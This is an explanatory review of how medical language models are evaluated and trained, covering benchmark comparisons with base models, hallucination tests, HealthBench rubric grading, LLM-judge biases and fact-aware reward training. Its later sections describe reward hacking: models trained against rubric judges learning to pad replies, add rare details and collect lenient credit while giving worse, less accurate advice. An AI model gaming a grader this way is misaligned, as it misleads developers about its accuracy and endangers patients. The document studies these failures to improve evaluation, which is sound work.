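| OpenBioLLM | Undisclosed | Unknown |

Clinical Camel is easy to mistake for a model trained on real patient-doctor conversations because its developers turned review articles and exam questions into dialogues. It learned a conversational format from these dialogues, but not how doctors reply to real patients.

A disappointing result for a model trained on papers is weak evidence about training on consultations. As Jeong and colleagues point out, the base model had often seen the same papers during pretraining, whereas private hospital messages would be new to it. Good results for Meditron wouldn't show that consultations teach medical facts either, because papers and guidelines usually explain the medicine in more detail than a doctor's two-line reply does.

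### Results from 2024

The extended study covered ten medical language models and added questions about clinical notes, such as whether a patient's record indicates diabetes. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the medical model was significantly better or worse than its base.

| Type of test | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
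| Medical knowledge, three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after training both models on the test's practice questions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after the same kind of training | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Much of the harm that medical training seems to do in the first four rows comes from the format of the answers. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it named more than one option, even if one of them was correct. When Jeong and colleagues forced the models to choose a single letter, the medical models did better than their base models in 16.9% of the knowledge comparisons without worked examples and worse in 14.6%, with no clear difference in the rest. The medical training had mostly made these models less reliable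 at answering in the required form, with little overall change in what they knew.

Medical training did help when the medical models and their base models were both then trained on exam questions. The medical models were never significantly worse on the knowledge tests, and they scored 1.6 percentage points higher on average. This supports the claim in *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) that pretraining on medical papers and guidelines helps a model that is later trained on exam questions. The advantage almost disappeared on clinical notes. It was also less consistent for the two OpenBioLLM models, which started from the newer Llama 3, than for the Meditron models, which started from Llama 2. The base models in this study are now old, and current ones have probably learned more medicine in pretraining, which leaves less for further medical training to add.

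Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, used 140 multiple-choice cases from the medical journal *JAMA* and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), chosen because the medical models' developers were unlikely to have used them in training. The table shows four of their pairs. The last column is based on Jeong and colleagues' list of base models.

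| Medical model and general model | JAMA cases | NEJM cases | Is the general model the actual base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 66.4% and 65.0% | 74.1% and 74.6% | Yes |
| OpenBioLLM-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9% and 57.1% | 30.0% and 64.3% | No, it was Llama-3-8B without chat training |
| BioMistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.9% and 52.1% | 37.2% and 46.4% | No, it was the earlier v0.1 |
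| Med42-70B and Llama-2-70B-chat | 52.9% and 45.7% | 56.5% and 43.5% | No, it was Llama-2-70B without chat training |

The study's 34-point gap between the two 8B models on NEJM cases therefore doesn't measure the effect of medical training, because Meta had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, while OpenBioLLM-8B's developers started from a model without that training. Jeong and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with its actual base, using three worked examples, and found it significantly worse on 30.8% of the knowledge tests and better on 7.7%. That is still a poor result, but much milder than a 34-point gap. In the only pair in the table where the general model was the true base, the two models scored about the same.

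Some of the lowest scores also can't be due to a lack of medical knowledge alone. PMC-LLaMA-7B got 2.3% on the NEJM cases, far below what random guessing would score. Dorfner and colleagues had to rearrange the prompt and change other settings to get usable answers from it.

Dorfner and colleagues also tested clinical tasks, but they scored several by similarity to a reference text, so the tasks with definite answers are more useful. On MedNLI, where a model decides whether one statement follows from a sentence in a clinical note, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 80.9% and its base 79.4%. JSL-MedMNX-7B, a medical version of Mistral, scored 79.3%, compared with 69.9% for the Mistral model the paper names as its base. Medical training can therefore come with a sizeable gain on a specific task even when scores on general medical cases barely change, as happened with JSL-MedMNX-7B.

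### Hallucinations in medical models

The same study tested for hallucination by giving the models long fictional patient records and asking questions, some of which the records didn't answer. OpenBioLLM-70B scored almost as well as its base model at finding information that was in the records (80.2% vs 81.7%), but much worse at recognising when information was missing (62.9% vs 91.7%). A model with this weakness could tell a clinician that a patient has no allergies when the record doesn't mention allergies.

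Dorfner and colleagues conclude that medical models carry a higher risk of hallucination, but their results are mixed, since JSL-MedMNX-7B did better than its base model on the same test. The difference may depend on whether the training data included questions whose correct answer was that the information was missing, but neither model's developers have disclosed their data.

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested BioMistral on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries, using GPT-4o to compare its answers with a key. BioMistral got 63.8% right. Its accuracy was 74.1% when the question came with one summary and 38.9% when it came with three. GPT-4o labelled 98.0% of the wrong answers as containing factual errors, 82.2% as incompletely reasoned and 5.2% as citing invented sources.

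These figures can't show whether medical training caused the errors. Liao and colleagues chose BioMistral partly because it was prone to hallucination, and its base model wasn't among the five models they tested. The length of the records may have caused much of the difficulty, and would be a problem for any small model of that generation.

*DocTalk* compares models before and after training, but on discharge summaries rather than consultations. Llama-3-Med42-8B's accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 93.5% to 94.3% after it was trained to answer questions about the summaries. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that at least 85% of the test questions had the same correct answer, presumably yes, so this version of the test leaves little room to show a gain in knowledge. The scores also can't be compared directly with the older ones for LLaMA and Alpaca.

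### Gains reported for models trained on conversations

The most direct evidence in favour of training on conversations comes from Wu and colleagues. They pretrained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 4.8 million papers and 30,000 textbooks, then compared several mixtures of fine-tuning data. One had only exam questions with explanations written by ChatGPT. Another added conversations from the ChatDoctor and MedAlpaca collections.

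| Fine-tuning data | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with explanations | 49.3% | 54.6% | 77.2% |
| The same, plus conversations | 54.4% | 55.8% | 77.0% |

The five-point gain on MedQA is unlikely to be due to chance, since the test has 1,273 questions. The other two changes are small enough to be noise. The cause of the gain is also uncertain, because MedAlpaca's collection includes material from medical wikis and flashcards as well as dialogue. Wu and colleagues, who also used GPT-4 to reword the instructions that came with the conversations, credit the greater variety of questions. If they are right, other varied data might have helped as much. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that conversations can only change style.

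*BioInstruct* (2023) reports gains from training on a wider range of biomedical instructions instead of consultations. After this training, LLaMA-7B scored more than six points higher on MedMCQA than the base model. Since the original LLaMA had no instruction training, some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. A comparison with a model trained on an equal number of general instructions would separate this effect from any gain in medical knowledge.

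Yang and colleagues report that Zhongjing clearly outperformed its base model, Ziya-LLaMA. They tested the models on dialogues held back from their own collection, including 200 questions meant to provoke harmful answers, and on a separate set of 6,000 single questions. Human experts compared the answers for safety, which covered accuracy, risk to the patient and ethics. GPT-4 judged professionalism and fluency together.

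Expert verdicts are stronger evidence than a similarity score, but these weren't fully independent. According to the paper's appendix, the experts could consult GPT-4's opinion on safety. The evaluation also combined accuracy with ethics, so a model could win by refusing an improper request, without knowing any more medicine.

The gain over Ziya-LLaMA also can't be credited to the conversations alone. Yang and colleagues first pretrained the model on textbooks, hospital records and other medical text. After fine-tuning, they trained it again using medical experts' rankings of its answers. Without the pretraining, the largest loss was in professionalism, and without the rankings, the largest losses were in safety and length. They didn't test a version without the doctors' conversations, so the results support the training process as a whole but don't show what the conversations contributed.

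Zhongjing also beat HuatuoGPT in all three categories. Yang and colleagues find this notable because they say HuatuoGPT's developers used 26 million training examples, but the HuatuoGPT paper describes a far smaller mixture. The two models also have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their training data.

One published example raises doubts about how closely the evaluation examined medical content. A patient with an itchy, peeling rash had been taking loratadine, an antihistamine. HuatuoGPT advised stopping oral antihistamines because they might make the allergy worse, then suggested cetirizine, another antihistamine. Yang and colleagues criticise the reply for recommending a drug without asking questions first, but don't mention the contradiction.

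Zhao and colleagues published exam scores for Aquila-Med's base model before and after they continued pretraining it on medical text. The score on medical subjects in MMLU, a broad academic test, rose from 42.9% to 49.3%. The MedQA score rose from 38.7% to 41.6%, but that test has 1,273 questions, so the change could be due to chance. The other three scores changed by less than one point, and two of them fell.

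After the next stage, fine-tuning on a mixture of consultations and exam questions, the MMLU score rose again, to 56.2%. The exam questions are the more obvious explanation, since they gave the model practice in the test's format. The paper has no MedQA or MedMCQA scores for this stage, so it can't show whether the consultations helped or hurt on those tests.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge Aquila-Med's conversations on style as well as medical content. For single questions, GPT-4 had to consider whether the model used a doctor's "tone, manner, and vocabulary" and whether the diagnosis and treatment were sound. For longer dialogues, it rated "proficiency in medicine" from 1 to 5. The lowest rating was for "Using plain languages with no medical terminology", while the highest required every medical statement to be correct. A correct explanation in words a patient could understand might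 therefore get the lowest rating.

### Why exam scores and advice can diverge

Exam questions leave out much of a doctor's work. They provide the relevant symptoms and test results, list the possible answers and require one decision. A patient may leave out the key symptom, ask about the wrong problem or need to know how urgent the situation is.

A model can stop giving important medical advice after fine-tuning without its exam score changing. Suppose an exam describes a man with stomach pain who takes ibuprofen every day, and asks whether he should continue it, double the dose, stop it or add aspirin. The model might correctly choose "stop" before and after fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning, it might no longer tell real patients to get emergency help if they pass black stools, much as the Dartmouth models dropped most of their safety-net advice.

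A model can also choose the correct option on a multiple-choice question but explain it incorrectly. One sample question in Wu and colleagues' paper concerns a man with high blood pressure, low potassium and a high bicarbonate level of 33. PMC-LLaMA correctly chose an excess of the hormone aldosterone as the cause. But its explanation described the bicarbonate as low and the man's blood pressure as having worsened after he took dexamethasone, a drug not in the question. This answer would get full marks on an exam, even though the explanation would mislead a patient or doctor who read it.

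A model can score well on medical exams and still give poor advice. PMC-LLaMA averaged 64.4% on the three exams, compared with 55.0% for ChatGPT, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it did less well in free conversation. It suggested that a patient with a minor problem under the tongue might have a rather severe disease, and it recommended prescription medicine to someone with low libido who was trying to conceive, when everyday measures should have come first.

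Another of PMC-LLaMA's replies, which Wu and colleagues present as a success, has a more serious fault. A teenager with repeated urinary infections wrote that she had developed allergies to all antibiotics. PMC-LLaMA sensibly recommended a urine culture, but then told her to take "appropriate antibiotics for appropriate duration" and didn't mention the allergies. ChatGPT's advice was more general, but it told her to inform a urologist about the allergies and ask about other treatments. An exam question about this patient would probably test whether the model considered the allergies, and one of the answer options would remind it to.

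A model's advice can also improve while its exam scores fall. A model that learns to ask patients for missing details may answer an exam question with another question and get no marks. Another may explain two plausible options when the scoring program accepts only one. BioMedGPT-LM, a model trained on papers, did significantly worse than its base model on every clinical-note test when the prompt included no worked examples, often because it refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. When Jeong and colleagues made it choose one of the listed options, it did significantly better than its base on half of the same tests. Developers whose model scores lower on an exam after fine-tuning should run this check before concluding that the model has lost medical knowledge.

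## Measuring accuracy separately from style, and training for it

Exam scores don't measure whether a model gives patients safe advice, so developers need to check the medical content of its replies separately from their style. They can also use these checks in training, to reward the model more for safe advice than for sounding like a doctor.

### The test procedure

The developers give the fine-tuned model and its base model the same patients' messages, none of which were in the training data. Both models need the same instructions and length limit, and the correct chat format. If one can look up documents, the other should have the same documents. Apart from random variation, any difference between the replies then comes from the fine-tuning.

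Next, a person or a language model splits each reply into claims that each state one fact or give one instruction. A checker compares every claim with a current guideline or drug reference and labels it supported, refuted or uncertain. The checker also needs the patient's message, because advice that is right for most people can be wrong for someone who is pregnant or takes a blood thinner.

Claims about a patient's own history need to be checked against a different source, the medical record. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for hospital summaries that doesn't use a language model. It splits the summary and the record into short statements, then compares their numbers, dates and negations. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, its precision was 0.89 and its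 recall was 0.82. Such a checker can catch a dose that differs from the record, but not a recorded dose that was wrong for the patient.

Checking the claims in a reply can't reveal missing advice, so before reading any replies, clinicians should also list what a safe answer to each message must contain. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has a separate category for a missing emergency trigger, which covers replies that leave out warning signs or the conditions for urgent referral. The list should include only advice whose omission would matter. If it includes everything a thorough doctor might mention, the longer reply will usually score higher.

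At least two clinicians then grade each reply without knowing which model wrote it or how the others graded it. They mark accuracy, harmful omissions and writing quality separately. Hiding the model's name isn't enough if clinicians can recognize the model by its style.

To keep style from affecting the accuracy grades, an editor or another language model rewrites the fine-tuned and base models' replies in the same plain style, keeping every claim, warning and mistake. A new group of clinicians then grades the rewritten replies. Suppose the fine-tuned model scored 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy and the base model 3.6 before rewriting, but 3.9 and 3.8 afterward. Style would then account for about 0.5 of the original 0.6-point gap. But a language model may correct a dose or add a standard warning as it rewrites, so someone has to compare the claims before and after.

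Finally, the developers test the grading method by planting known errors in safe replies. This test works for human graders, LLM judges, and similarity scores.

### One reply worked through

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives this reply to the patient whose stomach burns after two weeks of ibuprofen: "Hello, and thank you for your query. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining, so please stop taking it. For your back, take paracetamol instead, two 500 mg tablets every two hours. The burning will be gone within a week. Take care."

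| Claim or omission | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining | Supported | A well-known side effect |
| Stop taking it | Supported | Fits this patient's symptoms |
| Take paracetamol instead | Supported | Easier on the stomach |
| Two 500 mg tablets every two hours | Refuted | Up to 12 g a day, three times the usual adult maximum |
| The burning will be gone within a week | Uncertain | Likely, but an ulcer could last longer |
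| Signs of bleeding that need emergency care | Missing | On the clinicians' list for this message |

Three of the five claims are right, but the reply is dangerous. A clinician should fail it for accuracy because of the dose, and separately for the missing warning. Both verdicts should stay the same if an editor removes the greeting and sign-off. If the accuracy score drops after that edit, the grader was giving credit for courtesy.

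Developers can also use the same message to test a score with a planted error. The clinicians write a safe reply that says to take paracetamol every four to six hours, then make a copy that says every two hours. The score should be much lower for the copy if developers want to use it as evidence of medical accuracy.

### How many questions the test needs

Suppose 90% of the base model's replies are accurate and fine-tuning lowers this to 85%. With separate questions for each model, the number needed per model is approximately

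n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result is about 680 questions per model, or 1,360 replies to grade. The studies with ten messages or 20 graded exchanges had little chance of detecting a drop of this size.

Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number. Only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong help to separate them. If b is the share that only the base model gets right and c the share that only the fine-tuned model gets right, then

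n = 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

In every row of this table, the base model is right 90% of the time and the fine-tuned model 85%.

| How far the models fail on the same questions | Only base model right (b) | Only fine-tuned model right (c) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 13.5% | 8.5% | 690 |
| Often | 8% | 3% | 345 |
| Nearly always | 6% | 1% | 220 |

A fine-tuned model usually shares many of its base model's gaps, so 345 is a reasonable first guess. A pilot test can give better values of b and c. Having a second clinician grade each reply makes the verdicts more reliable but doesn't double the number of questions.

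Large changes take far fewer cases to detect. About 50 suitable messages per model are enough to detect a fall like the one at Dartmouth, where safety-net advice went from 18% of drafts to 2%. Developers can therefore test for missing warnings on a small set of messages that clearly call for one.

A lenient grader makes the test less sensitive. Suppose a grader passes 95% of accurate replies but also 40% of inaccurate ones. The true five-point drop then appears as a 2.75-point drop, and the test with separate questions needs about 2,200 per model instead of 680.

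Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, which compared two chatbots on medical calculations. Manual graders rated 86% of one chatbot's responses accurate and 62% of the other's. An LLM judge given the expected answers passed 89% and 77%. The judge ranked the chatbots correctly but halved the gap between them, because its pass rate was 15 percentage points above the manual rating for the weaker chatbot and only 3 points above it for the stronger one.

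### Rubric grading in HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to grade open-ended health answers more consistently. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each of its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful content. A language model checks the reply against one criterion at a time, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

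A hypothetical rubric for the ibuprofen patient gives 8 points for advising the patient to stop, 10 for mentioning the signs of bleeding, 4 for suggesting paracetamol and 3 for asking about other medicines, and deducts 8 for advising the patient to continue. The reply with the paracetamol overdose earns 12 of the 25 points, or 48%. It would earn the same score with a safe dose, because no criterion covers the dose.

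OpenAI compared the verdicts of its grader, GPT-4.1, with those of physicians on whether replies met certain criteria. It used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Plain agreement would be misleading because a grader that always answered "met" would agree with physicians 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and Borgohain and Mariathas report that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

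Later tests are mostly consistent with this. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians on the same judgements. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, the graders scored lower than physicians, at about 0.67 against 0.73, but on only 52 English cases. Physicians disagree mainly about borderline replies. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, they split on 38.5% of cases where most of them had failed the reply, but on only 1.9% where nearly all had passed it. Agreement with physicians is therefore a modest standard, and a grader that meets it can still be wrong about many individual replies.

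| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 63.3 | 42.0 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 44.4 |

OpenAI published the scores for GPT-4o and o3. The other two come from *Baichuan-M3* (2026), in which the Chinese company Baichuan describes its medical model of the same name. Newer models have probably passed these scores. For example, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performs about as well on health evaluations as OpenAI's frontier models.

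Small differences between published scores may come from the use of different graders. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation. How much more lenient it was depended on the type of criterion, so no single correction could remove the difference. A developer should grade the base model and the fine-tuned model with the same grader instead of taking one of the scores from another paper.

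### Planted errors that rubrics miss

HealthBench's rubrics miss many dangerous errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took o3's replies to 500 HealthBench conversations and had another model make 1,921 copies, each with one error added. They then compared each copy's rubric score with the original's.

| Planted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Damaged copy scored higher |
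|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 73% | 24% | 4% |
| Wrong treatment | 61% | 34% | 6% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 34% | 56% | 11% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 20% | 69% | 12% |
| Invented evidence | 19% | 66% | 16% |
| All 13 types | 31% | 58% | 11% |

Most of these errors were medically important. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, looked at a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They said this in every review of a wrong dose. Yet the rubrics favoured the original in only a fifth of those pairs.

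Physicians who write a rubric can predict that a reply might fail to send a patient to hospital, but they can't list every wrong number it might contain. On HealthBench Professional, a newer set of tasks for clinicians, the scores were the same for 89% of pairs. Its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample.

Farrow and colleagues also took 380 pairs whose rubric scores were tied and used a program that splits a reply into claims and searches the web for evidence supporting each one. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original replies, and nobody checked whether those claims were wrong. Such a program is useful for choosing which claims a clinician should read first, but its flags don't give a reliable error rate.

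### Mistakes and biases of LLM judges

The choice of judge matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 83% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 62%. Qwen wrongly passed 37% of the criteria and wrongly failed 1%, so nearly all its mistakes favoured the model being graded.

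Many of the errors arose because judges often gave full credit when a reply met only one part of a two-part criterion. For example, a reply could pass "advises stopping ibuprofen and lists signs of bleeding" without mentioning bleeding. In other cases, judges inferred a statement that wasn't there or accepted a reply because it was on roughly the right topic. Developers can avoid some of these errors by putting only one requirement in each criterion.

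Rubrics can also favour long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated that 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is for including something and only 22.5% is for being correct or avoiding something, so a longer reply has more chances to collect points. To offset this, HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which means a reply of 4,000 characters loses about six points. This discourages padding, but it also penalises replies that need to be long.

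Before relying on a judge, developers should compare it with clinicians on their own kind of data. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded 159 replies without seeing each other's verdicts or the automatic judge's, and their majority vote served as the reference. The rules for *JHealthBench-L* exclude any judge that gives the same verdict on fewer than 90% of items when it grades them three times. If the judge and a tested model come from the same developer, the rules also require reporting that model's rank under a second judge.

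Automatic grading is cheap enough to use alongside grading by clinicians. The paired test with 345 questions produces 690 replies. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on every reply, they need about 115 hours in total. Farrow and colleagues paid less than seven cents per damaged reply for grading. At that price, an LLM judge could apply rubrics to all 690 replies for under $50. Clinicians could then grade a random sample, along with every reply in which the judge or a claim checker found a serious problem. They would still have to spend time writing the rubrics.

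### Claim-level scoring in HealthBench-Hallu

Baichuan's team built HealthBench-Hallu to measure false statements directly. It uses the same conversations as HealthBench, but GPT-5 splits each reply into claims and a search program looks for evidence in medical sources such as guidelines. The program labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain, and the hallucination rate is

H = (refuted claims + 0.5 × uncertain claims) / all claims

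The reply with the paracetamol overdose has one refuted and one uncertain claim out of five, so H is 30%. Adding ten true but unnecessary facts would lower H to 10%, but the patient would be in just as much danger. The missing warning about bleeding doesn't affect H, so developers need a separate count of omissions.

Baichuan-M3's 3.5% rate is a share of claims, not of replies. When the team tested programs that extract claims, the better ones found about 47 per text. If a reply to a patient has that many, the model's refuted rate of 2.45% means slightly more than one refuted claim per reply on average. Many of these may be trivial, but the formula gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong dose.

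### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers can train a model on such scores with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a message, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. The model can learn to give a warning that the doctor left out, because it isn't trained to reproduce the doctor's wording as it would be in supervised fine-tuning. The TADPOLE training at Dartmouth had a similar aim but used pairs of better and worse replies.

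A model can also learn to raise its score without giving better advice, which researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used three frontier models to check the judge's grading. Of the criteria the judge had newly credited, all three rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain, although the training reward kept rising.

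A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's reply on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its replies were longer and contained more false claims. The result also shows that LLM judges don't always favour length, since these models marked the longer replies down without a list of content to look for.

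*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar pattern in medical consultations. Rubric training raised the models' coverage of the required content by five points but lowered the appropriateness of their replies by 28. The measured loss was smaller when the judge came from the same model family as the training judge than when it came from another family. Developers should therefore evaluate a trained model with a different judge from the one used in training, and preferably with clinicians.

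### Rewarding factual accuracy in Baichuan-M3

Baichuan's team had seen reward hacking in its previous model, Baichuan-M2. Once the model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details that could score extra points, which made hallucinations more likely. For Baichuan-M3, the team added claim checking to the reward.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each reply's share of false claims can fail in two ways. The model can dilute its errors with true but useless statements, or it can write short, vague replies that contain little to check. In the team's experiments, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations but badly damaged the HealthBench score. The final version groups similar claims, so that repeating a true statement in other words earns nothing, and calculates the reward as

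R = R(task) + λ × R(fact)

R(task) is the rubric score, from 0 to 1. R(fact) is the negative of the weighted share of claims that the checker labels refuted or uncertain. The weight λ is close to 0 when the rubric score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95, so the model can learn to give useful answers before the full penalty applies.

| Version | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
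|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without fact-aware training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Fact-aware training cut refuted claims by almost half and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. That seems worthwhile for medical advice, especially as the lost points may have come partly from risky details. However, HealthBench-Hallu uses much the same checking process as the training, although with a better claim extractor and live searches. The model may have learned to avoid the claims this process flags more than it avoids other errors. Blind grading by clinicians would be a more independent test.

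The training seems to have made the model better at using what it already knew. *Baichuan-M3* tested whether the model knew the facts behind its refuted claims. After training, a smaller share of these claims contradicted facts the model knew, and a larger share reflected mistaken beliefs. The paper concludes that the training didn't add new knowledge. A model that has never learned about a drug interaction will still need that information from another source.

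The reward formula also has a weakness. The table shows the total reward for replies in which a fifth of the weighted claims are refuted or uncertain.

| Rubric score | λ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.751 |

A reply with this many bad claims gets a higher total at a rubric score of 0.80 than at 0.95, so a model could raise its total by meeting fewer criteria. With only 5% bad claims, the total rises steadily with the rubric score. The problem should therefore fade as the model becomes more accurate, but developers who use the formula for a weaker model should watch for it.

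The weights on claims may not reflect medical importance. The program gives a claim more weight if it closely resembles a sentence in the reply, so a harmless remark can get as much weight as a dose. Adding distinct true statements to a reply can still reduce the penalty for a false one, though paraphrasing the same statement can't.

Checking thousands of claims during training is only practical with shortcuts, and these introduce errors. The team used a small model to extract claims, and it found only 73% of those that GPT-5 found. The program also stores verdicts and reuses them for claims with similar meanings. This cut searches by about 85%, but the team acknowledges that the program may treat claims with slightly different doses as the same. A wrong dose could then receive the verdict for a safe one. Requiring an exact match of drug names, numbers and units before reusing a verdict would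 guard against this and take little computation.

### Learning from simulated consultations

Google's AMIE, a conversational diagnosis system, was trained on both real consultations and simulated ones in which language models play the patient and the doctor. Simulated consultations can cover rare emergencies and continue after the doctor asks a question, unlike the two-message exchanges in HealthCareMagic. *Baichuan-M3* credits AMIE with strong communication in simulated consultations. Developers would have to train one version with the real consultations and one without to find out how much those consultations contributed.

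Baichuan's team also used simulated patients and rewarded its model for collecting the information needed for a diagnosis. Rewarding only the outcome of the whole conversation made the model ask redundant questions. Penalising repetition across the whole conversation reduced them, but the questions no longer followed a logical order. The team got a better balance by penalising the exchange in which a fault occurred.

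Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for the questions it asked on ScanBench, its developers' own test with 303 simulated cases, more than 20 points above experienced physicians. But each case has a checklist of about 29 items, which favours a model that asks about everything, and real patients may stop answering long before the twentieth question. The simulated patients are also unusually easy to interview. The developers made them passive because more talkative ones had made training unstable, and the patients interrupt with a question of their own in only a quarter of the training conversations.

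### What retrieval can and can't replace

With retrieval, developers can correct outdated advice by replacing a document. When the guidance on topiramate changes, for example, they can remove the old guideline the same day. Retraining takes longer, and the model may still give some of the old advice afterward.

Kumar and colleagues built a chatbot that combines retrieval with 11 medical calculators run by ordinary software. When clinicians wrote their requests in full sentences, none of its results were wrong, compared with 17% for the same language model on its own. When they used medical shorthand, 2.4% of its results were wrong, all for a score that estimates the risk of a blood clot in the lung. Each time, the calculator worked correctly, but the language model had given it the wrong details about the patient. The test covered only tasks for which the chatbot had a suitable tool, so the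 gain would be smaller for patients' questions in general.

In the study by Sakib and colleagues, retrieval raised an overall quality score by 27%, but the models' score for naming the right medical terms stayed below 10%, partly because the scoring program did not accept synonyms. Similarity in meaning makes up 30% of the overall score, so that score can rise when a model repeats the language of the retrieved documents.

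Retrieval works with an existing model, but it needs a well-maintained collection of documents and a search for every answer. Fact-aware reward training needs many searches and a lot of computing before release, but Baichuan-M3 achieved its low hallucination rate without looking anything up when it answered. Retrieval has no reward for a model to exploit, but the search can return the wrong document, and the model can ignore or misread the right one.

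Developers can fine-tune a model on conversations and also give it documents. To test whether the fine-tuning still adds anything, they can run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same questions, each with and without the documents. If both models' replies with documents are equally accurate after rewriting, the fine-tuning has mainly changed the style, and an instruction in the prompt might do that more cheaply.
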